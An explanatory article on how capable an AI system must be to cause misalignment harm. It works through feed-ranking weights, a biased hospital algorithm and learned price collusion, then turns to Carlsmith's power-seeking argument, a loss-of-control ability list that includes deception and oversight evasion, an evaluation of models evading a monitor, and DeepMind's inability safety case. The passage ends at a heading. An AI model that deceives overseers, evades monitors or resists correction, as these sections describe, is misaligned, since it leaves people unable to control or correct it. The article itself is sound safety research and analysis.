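# How capable an AI system must be to cause harm through misalignment

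## What capability, misalignment and harm mean, and how a feed is ranked

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it affects, or its makers, want. A system can pursue something in this sense without having a wish or a plan. Software that sorts posts by expected clicks, for example, pursues clicks. Researchers disagree about how capable such a system must be to do real harm. Some think social media feeds, which most people would not say have minds, began doing harm years ago. Others worry only about systems that could outwit the people in charge of them.

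Much of this disagreement comes from the word "harm", which covers everything from a worse hour online to human extinction. There is no reason to expect one threshold of ability to fit both. Someone who calls a simple ranking program dangerous and someone who thinks only a very advanced system is dangerous may both be right, because they mean different dangers. "Misaligned" is nearly as ambiguous, because its meaning depends on whom the system is misaligned with.

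### Misaligned with whom

A video app that automatically plays the next clip can be aligned with its developer but misaligned with its user. The company wants long viewing times and gets them, while a user who wanted to watch for twenty minutes loses two hours. If the clips also flatter the user with falsehoods about an election, the user and the company may both be happy with that, but the app is still misaligned with society.

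Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three things that researchers mean by an aligned system:

- **Task reliability.** The system does what its developers and users intend, and it is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. A chatbot that invents facts fails here.
- **Social judiciousness.** The system, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen bad trends in society. One of the paper's examples is the recommender system, meaning software that picks and orders items for a user. It can maximise clicks exactly as its designers wished and still count as misaligned.
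- **Takeover avoidance.** The system does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject. The worry here is about future systems, smarter than humans, that hide their aims until nobody can interfere.

The choice among these definitions partly determines how capability relates to harm, before any evidence is considered. If misalignment means falling short at the task, more capable systems are less misaligned, more or less by definition. If it means a risk of takeover, the danger comes from competence, again by definition. Only the social meaning leaves open whether harm comes from competence or incompetence. Jha and colleagues give predictive policing software trained on biased records as a case of harm from incompetence, while a highly persuasive chatbot in the wrong hands does harm because it is good at persuading people.

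The meanings can also conflict in practice. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts should reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover might object to that training unless it comes with safeguards, since a more competent system may also be better at evading its overseers. A broad definition that covers users, developers and society avoids choosing between the meanings in advance, but it requires anyone who claims a system is misaligned to say who is harmed.

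### Capability, propensity, access and exposure

Capability is what a system can do under good conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Access is the permissions, tools and connections that people give a system, which determine what it can affect. Exposure is how many people the system reaches and for how long.

All four apply to a delivery driver. Her capability includes taking a van through tight bends at speed on an empty test track. Her propensity is how she tends to drive on her ordinary round, where she speeds when she is running late. She has access to a van but not to a forty-tonne lorry, because her employer gave her the keys only to the van. Her exposure comes from a route that passes two schools, five days a week. A mediocre driver in a lorry on a crowded street can do far more damage than a racing driver on a bicycle, because the risk to pedestrians depends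 on all four factors and a test-track score measures only capability.

AI systems combine the four in very different proportions. A recommender system has a narrow capability, ranking items, and little access, since it cannot send an email or move money, but its exposure can be enormous. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) may work for a single company and have almost no contact with the public, yet have the passwords to that company's servers. Comparing the capability of the two systems therefore only partly shows which is more dangerous.

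### How an engagement-ranked feed works

The social media feed is the standard example of a limited system that may do widespread harm, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Most large feeds rank posts using engagement, meaning recorded user reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for benefit to the user, which is harder to measure.

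X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its feed than most companies. It first released code in March 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the system a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use. The release included the system's formula, which no major platform had published before.

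Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's part in riots in that country, sets out the steps as of 2023. When a user opened X, the software gathered up to about 1,500 candidate posts, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, took in thousands of features of the user, the post and their history. It had around 48 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny beside a modern chatbot. For each post it estimated the chance that this particular user would like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplied each chance by a weight, added up the results and put the posts with the highest totals at the top:

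score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight for that reaction. The network learns to predict these chances from past behaviour, and the company sets the weights.

In the 2023 table that Amnesty International reproduces from X's published file, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author answers gets 75. Negative feedback, such as a block, a mute or a tap on "show less", has a weight of −74, and a report −369.

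In an invented example that counts only likes and replies, a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 2% chance of liking post B and a 5% chance of replying to it.

- A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235.
- B scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685.

B goes first, although the user is only a tenth as likely to like it.

The weights multiply predicted chances, not counts of things that have already happened, so they don't mean that X values one reply as much as 27 likes. Replies are also much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the total at all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's undated walkthrough of X's later code, takes this point from the comments in the code. The scores only set the order of posts, so B won't necessarily get three times A's audience, even though its score is almost three times as high.

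The formula accounts for displeasure only if users register it by pressing a button. If B has a 0.7% chance of negative feedback and A has none, B's score drops to 0.167 and B loses its place. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one, and it has no term for whether the post is true or whether the user was glad to have read it. Amnesty International found no evidence that the ranking model assesses a post's substance or potential harm before boosting it, apart from separate filters for material that breaks the platform's rules. Misaligned optimisation means raising a measured target in a way that damages something people want but the target leaves out. X's feed may be a real case, since researchers found that it tends to amplify posts at odds with users' own stated values, as reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*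 (2026).

### What X has published since

The 2023 weights illustrate how a feed can be ranked, but they no longer describe the current feed. Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that X stored them apart from the code because they need frequent adjustment, and that the company had already updated the published file once when he wrote. That update may be why an early reading in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* equated a reply with 27 reposts, twice the later figure.

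PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026. The predictions now come from a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1. Transformers are the type of neural network behind chatbots. The last step has hardly changed, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions.

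X released the weights themselves in August 2026, in a release covered by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists a like as still at 0.5, a reply as down to about 5, and copying a post's link at about 20, the highest value it gives. By early December the weight of a like had changed to 0.708, according to one user's reading of the code (Mick, *X AI Algorithm Update*).

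| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 2% | 5% | 0.685 | 0.26 |

So B still ranks higher in August, but by a smaller margin. With these chances, it ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than 4.5 times as much as a like. The ratio of reply weight to like weight was 27 in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, and it would be about 7 in December if the reply weight has stayed at 5.

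The real system has far more parts than this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predicted reactions in the August code and several adjustments made after the sum. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The formula now also includes a small reward for time spent on a post, 0.004 per second. Narayanan had considered it a strength of the 2023 formula that it seemed to have no such term, because people pause over trashy content they would never choose to engage with.

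One change in the August code matters a good deal for the question of capability, because the company altered the ranking by changing one number while the network's predictions stayed exactly as good as before. If two users follow each other, the code adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, making it 20. In the example, if post A comes from such a friend and B does not, A scores 0.30 and overtakes B. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change in a public post quoted by 404 Media. He said that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating content, and that favouring friends' posts cut it by an order of magnitude. That figure is Bier's own, and he called the change a "15x boost" where the code shows a fourfold one.

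Several commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside X can confirm that the live site runs the published code. This makes claims about X in particular less certain, but the arithmetic works the same way on any feed that ranks by weighted engagement.

### Three grades of harm

Harms from AI systems fall roughly into three grades, based on how far the harm spreads rather than how severe it is. The lowest grade is harm to individuals, such as a wasted evening, a worse mood or bad medical advice. It also includes a chatbot conversation that ends in one user's death.

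The next grade is harm to a society over time, such as growing hostility between political camps or the steady spread of false beliefs. This can happen even if no single user's evening looks alarming. It is the hardest grade of harm to prove because societies change for many reasons at once.

Severe harm means harm on the scale of many deaths, very large losses or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Authors set this threshold differently, so a claim that a system could or could not cause severe harm means little unless its author states the threshold.

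A single event can fall into more than one grade of harm. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum-seeker spread on X and elsewhere, and riots followed in several towns. Rioters attacked a mosque and tried to burn buildings that housed asylum-seekers. This harmed individuals, and Amnesty International argues that it also harmed society by leaving Muslims and migrants across the country less safe. Amnesty counted over 580 million views in two weeks for the posts of one far-right activist, Tommy Robinson. It blames X's design for much of the spread, but acknowledges that heavier use during a crisis and ordinary resharing by users could have raised the numbers. View counts and published code make it plausible that the feed played a role, but they don't show how many of those views a chronological feed would have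 produced.

### Four views

People tend to give one of four answers when asked how capable a system must be to cause harm. Some hold that very little intelligence is enough, because a simple program that pushes up a proxy across millions of people can do real damage without understanding any of it. Others argue that severe harm, at least, requires a set of advanced abilities, since a system without them cannot get past the people who would stop it. A third group thinks the damage depends more on what people connect a system to than on how clever it is. Finally, some critics of the industry say that companies do the harm by choosing the target and profiting from the result, and that talk of misaligned machines excuses them.

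## The view that little intelligence is enough

The best-known statement of this view comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the algorithms that select content on social media "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the entire world because they directly influence billions of people. He blames these algorithms, which he describes as "a few lines of code", for a good deal of recent political history, including the resurgence of fascism.

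That phrase understates how sophisticated the code is, since a feed like X's relies on a trained neural network. But the network only has to predict how a user will react to a post, so Russell is roughly right about the kind of ability involved. His claim about the damage is weaker, because he doesn't separate the share due to the feeds from the share due to politicians, broadcasters or hard times. His further claim that feeds make users more predictable needs evidence of its own. The view doesn't depend on either claim, since it requires only that a weak optimiser with a bad target and a huge audience can do real harm.

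Russell's book also gives a good example of a weak optimiser, the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It swims for longer when the glucose around it is increasing and tumbles more when the glucose is decreasing. It has no brain and, as far as anyone knows, no memory of where it has been. If every trail of glucose led to phenol, which is poisonous to it, the bacterium would keep following the trails. Glucose is a proxy for what keeps the bacterium alive, and the proxy fails when the environment changes in this way. A program that ranks by clicks moves towards more clicks in much the same way, but any harm falls on others rather than on the program.

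Today's feeds have little intelligence, yet Russell calls the trouble they cause a foretaste. He expects a more intelligent machine with the wrong objective to do far worse.

### Influence multiplied by time

DialecticEel, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, tried to put the argument into a formula in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems* (2022). The post starts with clinical trials, which are simple statistical comparisons with large effects on people's health. Companies run similar comparisons on their customers. In an A/B test, some users see version A of a page, others see version B, and the company keeps the version that scores better. The score is usually engagement, clicks or profit, none of which is the same as the user's wellbeing.

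The total effect of a company on a person is then

ΔH|C = ∫ (∂H/∂C)|ₜ dt

H stands for the human and C for the company, so ΔH|C is the whole change in the person that comes from the company. The term (∂H/∂C)|ₜ is how strongly the company affects the person at moment t. DialecticEel calls it the "interaction bandwidth", and locates it at the person's Markov blanket, a term for the boundary that all outside influence has to cross. For someone reading a feed, that mostly means the eyes and ears. The integral sign and dt add up the influence over every moment of contact. A rougher version is easier to use:

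|ΔH|C ≈ ⟨∂H/∂C⟩ · T

The bars around ΔH mean the size of the change, regardless of direction. The angle brackets mean an average, and T is the total contact time.

Suppose a feed shifts a user's opinion of some group by 0.001 points per hour on a 100-point scale. For someone who uses it two hours a day, T is 730 hours in a year and the shift is 0.73 points. A gifted speaker who shifts opinions a thousand times faster, at one point per hour, moves a listener by only half a point in a thirty-minute speech. The formula covers only one user, so the feed's total effect on a society is this shift multiplied by the number of users.

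The formula is nearly true by definition, since an average rate multiplied by a time always gives a total, so it can't show that feeds do harm. If the average influence is close to zero, the total can be small even when T is large. Influences also add up only if they push in the same direction. A user who sees left-wing posts in the morning and right-wing posts in the evening may end the year with the same views they started with, even if the "bandwidth" was high.

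The formula has no term for intelligence, so a more intelligent system can do more only by raising the average influence or by keeping people on the site longer. DialecticEel argues that potent content can raise the influence just as well. In the post's example, one item is so convincing that anyone who reads it sells everything they own and gives the proceeds to a firm called MegaCorp. MegaCorp's recommendation algorithm would only have to show people that item. DialecticEel accepts that a highly intelligent recommender could build up stronger effects by tracking each person over time, but says severe harm doesn't depend on this.

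### Two headlines and a count

Real content is much weaker than MegaCorp's, but a very simple program can still find the strongest item available. The usual tool is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who must divide coins between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that has paid best so far.

In a hypothetical example, a program in a news app chooses between two headlines for a story about a water company's routine test. One is "Water company publishes annual test results" and the other is "What they found in your tap water". The program shows each headline 10,000 times. The first gets 400 clicks and the second gets 600, so the program shows the second for the next billion views.

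If the click rates hold, the alarming headline gets 60 million clicks from the billion views after the trial, where the dull one would have got 40 million. The trial's result is not plausibly due to luck. The gap between the headlines is two percentage points, more than six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and two equally attractive headlines would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion trials. The trial took 20,000 views, or 0.002% of the billion that followed.

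The program keeps two counts and compares them. It holds no information about water, fear or truth, and a child with a tally sheet could do the same job. If one click in 500 led somebody to buy a water filter they didn't need, the alarming headline would sell 120,000 of them. Almost all of that harm comes from the size of the audience, which the app had before the program ran.

### Who wrote the alarming headline

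In a comment under the post, a user called Dagon objected that a simple result often takes a lot of complicated work. Clinical trials, Dagon wrote, are a tiny part of developing a treatment. By the time anyone runs one, many scientists and some fairly complicated data processing have already narrowed the options down to a drug worth testing. Dagon argued that finding or creating irresistible content would likewise almost certainly take a complex model, which might have to start afresh for each susceptible person.

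DialecticEel replied that making a drug is much harder than deciding which drug to give, but that the decision largely determines the outcome. If one piece of content worked on everybody, a bandit algorithm would be enough to find it. If no such content exists yet, people have an incentive to create it, because the platform rewards them with a larger audience.

This answers half of the objection. The tap-water headline needed a clever author, but the platform didn't have to employ one. Suppose headlines for a story average a 4% click rate, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The better of two headlines then averages about 4.3%. If thousands of people write 10,000 headlines, the best will get close to 6%. The counting rule is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the writers. Dagon's point about starting afresh for each reader is harder to dismiss. A writer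 can aim at a type of reader but seldom at one person, which probably limits how strongly a simple system can affect any individual.

Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", said most YouTube videos are products of an unhealthy feedback loop that coordinates human intelligence into a misaligned system. The commenter claimed to be smarter than YouTube's recommender and to have steered it fairly well towards useful videos, but warned that a recommender much smarter than its viewers would be far worse.

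Clementson (2026) has since made a similar case about false information in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. He argues that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. He calls engagement ranking a selection environment. In his view, the risks to the whole information supply could be serious even though experiments on whether feeds persuade people have had mixed results. An experiment that gives half its subjects a different feed can miss a change in the stock of posts, because both halves still draw on the same stock. He is interpreting existing findings, and a change in supply would have to be measured separately.

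If Clementson is right, "little intelligence is enough" is true of the ranking program but misleading about the whole arrangement. The program provides a target and an audience, but the intelligence comes from thousands of people, most of whom don't wish to do harm. A test of the program's ability would miss nearly all of that intelligence.

### A million healthy years

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate the damage, starting with users' time. Facebook users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube reported over 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix reported 140 million in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon put the total at 2.4 billion hours a day, which is equivalent to 100 million people using these services around the clock.

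They then assumed that this time is 1% worse than it would be with recommender systems that served users' real values. Over 100 million years of use annually, that is a loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is one year of life in full health, the unit that health economists use to compare treatments. For someone who spends an hour a day on these services, the loss is under four hours a year.

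The 1% is a guess, which Vendrov and Nixon call conservative. They say the answer could be off by two orders of magnitude either way, which gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million QALYs. The top of that range would mean that the time was worth nothing, or that the harm spilled over into the rest of people's lives. Vendrov adds that he has very low confidence that the post's numbers mean anything. The estimate also compares today's systems with better ones, not with having none. A user who is better off for having YouTube still adds to the million lost QALYs if a better YouTube is possible.

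Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four links the post gave as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third led to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he could not see how it supported the claim about damage to relationships. The fourth linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommender systems should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He wasn't convinced either way about whether recommender systems were a major problem. He argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt.

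Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism. In October 2021 they added a note to the post saying that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument that work on recommender systems would help researchers align more advanced AI later.

Some newer evidence supports Shah's caution. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panel surveys with records of what people did online, and found no statistically significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. Because the study covers platform use and only one kind of harm, it doesn't rule out harm from engagement ranking in general. But it is a reason not to treat the million years as an established loss. That estimate shows how a tiny effect could add up across billions of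 hours, but not whether the effect exists.

### Health-care costs as a proxy for need

The evidence is better in a case from American medicine, because researchers could see the software's target, its predictions and what happened to the patients afterwards. Health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

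*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th.

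The tool predicted cost about equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, and the paper gives barriers to getting care, low trust in the health system and discrimination as likely reasons. People who were ill but had received little care had low costs, and the hospital's rule treated low cost as a sign of good health.

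The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This software did one narrow task well, but it couldn't plan, persuade anybody or act on its own. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have contained the same bias. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target from cost alone to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same data and training process, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

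Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, and they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

The study measured who was selected, not how many people became sicker or died because they didn't get a place. The harm to their health is inferred from the programmes' reputation for improving outcomes. This is still stronger support for the view than the argument about feeds, because the mechanism is known and a larger dataset confirmed the pattern. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, which comes from predicting a badly chosen target. Detecting this fault doesn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing,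 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased target from the records of 1,024 patients.

### Programs that keep prices high

With pricing software, unlike in the health-care case, two simple programs can together produce a harm that nobody programmed into either. Economists began to discuss this around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), and the debate intensified after a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They simulated markets in which competing sellers set prices by Q-learning, one of the simplest methods for learning from trial and error.

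A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers. Each entry, Q(s, p), is its current estimate of what it will earn, now and later, by charging price p in situation s. Here the situation can simply be the prices that the sellers charged last time. After every round the program updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

α sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to the old estimate, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets relative to profit today. The last term is the highest entry in the table for the new situation, s′. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries another at random. With two sellers and ten possible prices, there are 100 situations and ten entries for each, so the table holds 1,000 numbers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that such a program starts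 with no set strategy and no knowledge of the market.

The simulated sellers ended up charging more than competition should allow. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), when one program cut its price, the other cut too, and then both prices slowly rose again. An invented example shows why this pattern keeps prices high. Two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price and 6 at a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 for one round. If two rounds of low prices follow, that seller earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 over the three rounds, compared with 30 for leaving the price alone. A program can learn that undercutting earns less from a table of past results, without any concept of a rival, a cartel or a customer.

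Later work has made this result look more fragile. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes research finding that Q-learning programs don't collude if they try enough random prices, and adds that there is no evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews a study in which collusion broke down when the programs moved to a different market from the one they had trained in. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that some learning algorithms will certainly not learn to collude.

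One of these findings complicates the link between intelligence and harm, because the programs with less information did more damage to customers. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could hold prices near the monopoly level, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned them charged competitive prices.

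Simulations can't show what happens to real customers, but petrol stations come closer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied Germany, where pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, explain how they inferred it from sudden changes in four habits:

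- how often a station changed its price in a day
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it reacted to jumps in the price of crude oil
- how it reacted to local weather

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. To account for this, the team used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt, assuming that head offices help to pay. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than merely making stations better run. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose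 only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. After that, a station was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Assad put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% where there were two stations and both adopted. The method also identifies adopters by their behaviour, so it will have misclassified some stations. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations were running the same program.

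Outsiders also don't know exactly how capable the software was. Its developers advertise machine learning that takes in costs, sales and competitors' prices, and they say that most customers let it run without human intervention. It is probably far more capable than a table of 1,000 numbers, but it can only set fuel prices. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre, a 40% higher margin adds €2 each time a driver fills a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

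## The view that severe harm needs a set of advanced abilities

People who think only advanced systems are dangerous can accept all the findings of the German petrol study, because they hold that harm stays limited as long as people can correct the system that causes it. Overpriced fuel is a real harm, but a station manager can switch the pricing software off, and the software won't do anything to stay on. The hospital tool didn't resist correction either, and changing its target removed most of its bias.

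Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the reasoning with some care. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He compares an ordinary technical failure, such as a nuclear meltdown, with losing control of a system that seeks power. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to escape the people who clean it up. The argument can be put in five steps:

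1. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has.
2. It does nothing to keep that power when people try to take it away.
3. People therefore have a good chance of stopping it before the damage becomes extreme.
4. So the most extreme harm probably comes from a system that acts against people's attempts to correct it.
5. Acting against correction, and succeeding, takes several abilities at once.

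Carlsmith finds it "much harder to see" why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" such a problem before it destroyed humanity's long-term potential, but he doesn't claim that they couldn't fail.

Diseases are an awkward case for the argument. The 1918 influenza virus couldn't plan or understand the people trying to stop it, yet it killed tens of millions. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy for misaligned AI than nuclear waste is, because they spread themselves, but he notes that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. That reply works if the harm in question is the permanent defeat of humanity, which no pandemic has come near, but not if it is a very large number of deaths.

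### Carlsmith's three properties

The systems that worry Carlsmith combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Software that found security flaws better than any human specialist would qualify, but a chess program that no human can beat would not, because winning at chess brings very little power. The system needn't match humans at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together.

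Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person travelling to New York, who buys a ticket, checks when the flight leaves and gets up early to pack. He also counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which looks ahead to future moves before choosing its next one. He doesn't count a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature without a model of what will happen next. He also doesn't count a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own.

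A system has strategic awareness if the model it uses to plan covers power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use those predictions when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they model roads and traffic but nothing as broad as the test requires.

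These three properties identify systems that deserve attention, but a system could have all three and still be harmless. Carlsmith says he errs towards a threshold that is necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that anyone will find one that is both. He counts power-seeking as high-impact if it collectively does something like a trillion dollars of damage, and the catastrophe he considers is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. He put the chance of that catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and he calls the estimate highly unstable.

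### Seven abilities and a dishonest bookkeeper

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) break the requirement down further into a list of abilities. They define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The list applies to active loss of control, where the system itself undermines the people in charge. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer exercise control, and the system doesn't have to resist anyone.

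The seven abilities are easier to follow with a human example, such as a bookkeeper who steals from a family firm.

| Ability | What it means | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting alone, carrying out plans, using tools and getting past obstacles | She takes small sums every week for three years |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | She tells the owner that sales are down |
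| Theory of mind | Working out what people believe and want | She can tell that the owner trusts her and his daughter doesn't |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its setting, such as whether it is in a test | She knows which week the auditors come |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | The thefts never show up in an audit |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something | She talks the owner out of hiring a second bookkeeper |
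| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself | No human can do this, though an accomplice might carry on after her dismissal |

The example shows why a single ability is seldom enough. A bookkeeper who lies well will probably lose her job within the year if she doesn't know when the auditors are coming, and knowing the date may not help her if she can't lie.

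It also shows how hard it is to say which abilities are essential. A thief whose employer never checks the accounts has little need for situational awareness or lying. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about what combination of abilities, and what level of each, a system would need for loss of control to occur. The abilities may also interact in ways nobody understands yet, so testing each one separately might not reveal when a system had reached that point. Bengio and colleagues add that the system must also have a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, and that people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

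Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turn the idea of a necessary combination into arithmetic. They give each model a score for misaligned motive (M), a score for harm-enabling capability (C) and a score for evading monitoring (E), and multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Multiplying the scores penalises a single weak ability far more than averaging them would. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.8 and 0.9 on two abilities but only 0.1 on evading monitors gets 0.072. A model that scores 0.5 on all three gets 0.125, despite its lower average.

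The team scored 13 models this way and ran them through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.57 when the team compared scores and failures for each model in each scenario. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attributed to a difference in evading the monitor.

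This is decent evidence that capability alone predicts such failures poorly. It is no evidence that severe harm requires evasion, because the team counted a failure only when the model completed the harmful objective and the monitor missed it. If the monitor had flagged a model that did the same damage, the team would have counted that as a success for oversight. That may be reasonable in a simulation, but in the real world it matters whether anyone can act on the alarm in time.

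### A safety case that rests on inability

If severe harm requires certain abilities, developers can rule it out by showing that a model lacks them. They don't need to find out what the model is inclined to do.

Such reasoning usually takes the form of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For a lift, the claim might be that it can safely carry eight people, and the evidence might be load tests on the cable. The argument would explain why those tests cover the loads and wear the cable will undergo in use. In an inability case, the claim is that the system can't do some harmful thing, and the evidence comes mostly from tests in which the system tried and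 failed.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Write H for "the misaligned model causes severe harm", S for "it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans" and A for "it has at least basic situational awareness". Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing. The argument is then

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

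The argument is valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, so DeepMind needed to show only one gap. It tested for both abilities with proxy tasks and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet the requirement. But results on those tasks cannot show that severe harm requires these abilities, and if it doesn't, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

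DeepMind appealed to expert consensus to argue that a model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm. It based the stealth requirement on an analogy with its own staff. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees.

### What the outside reviewers found

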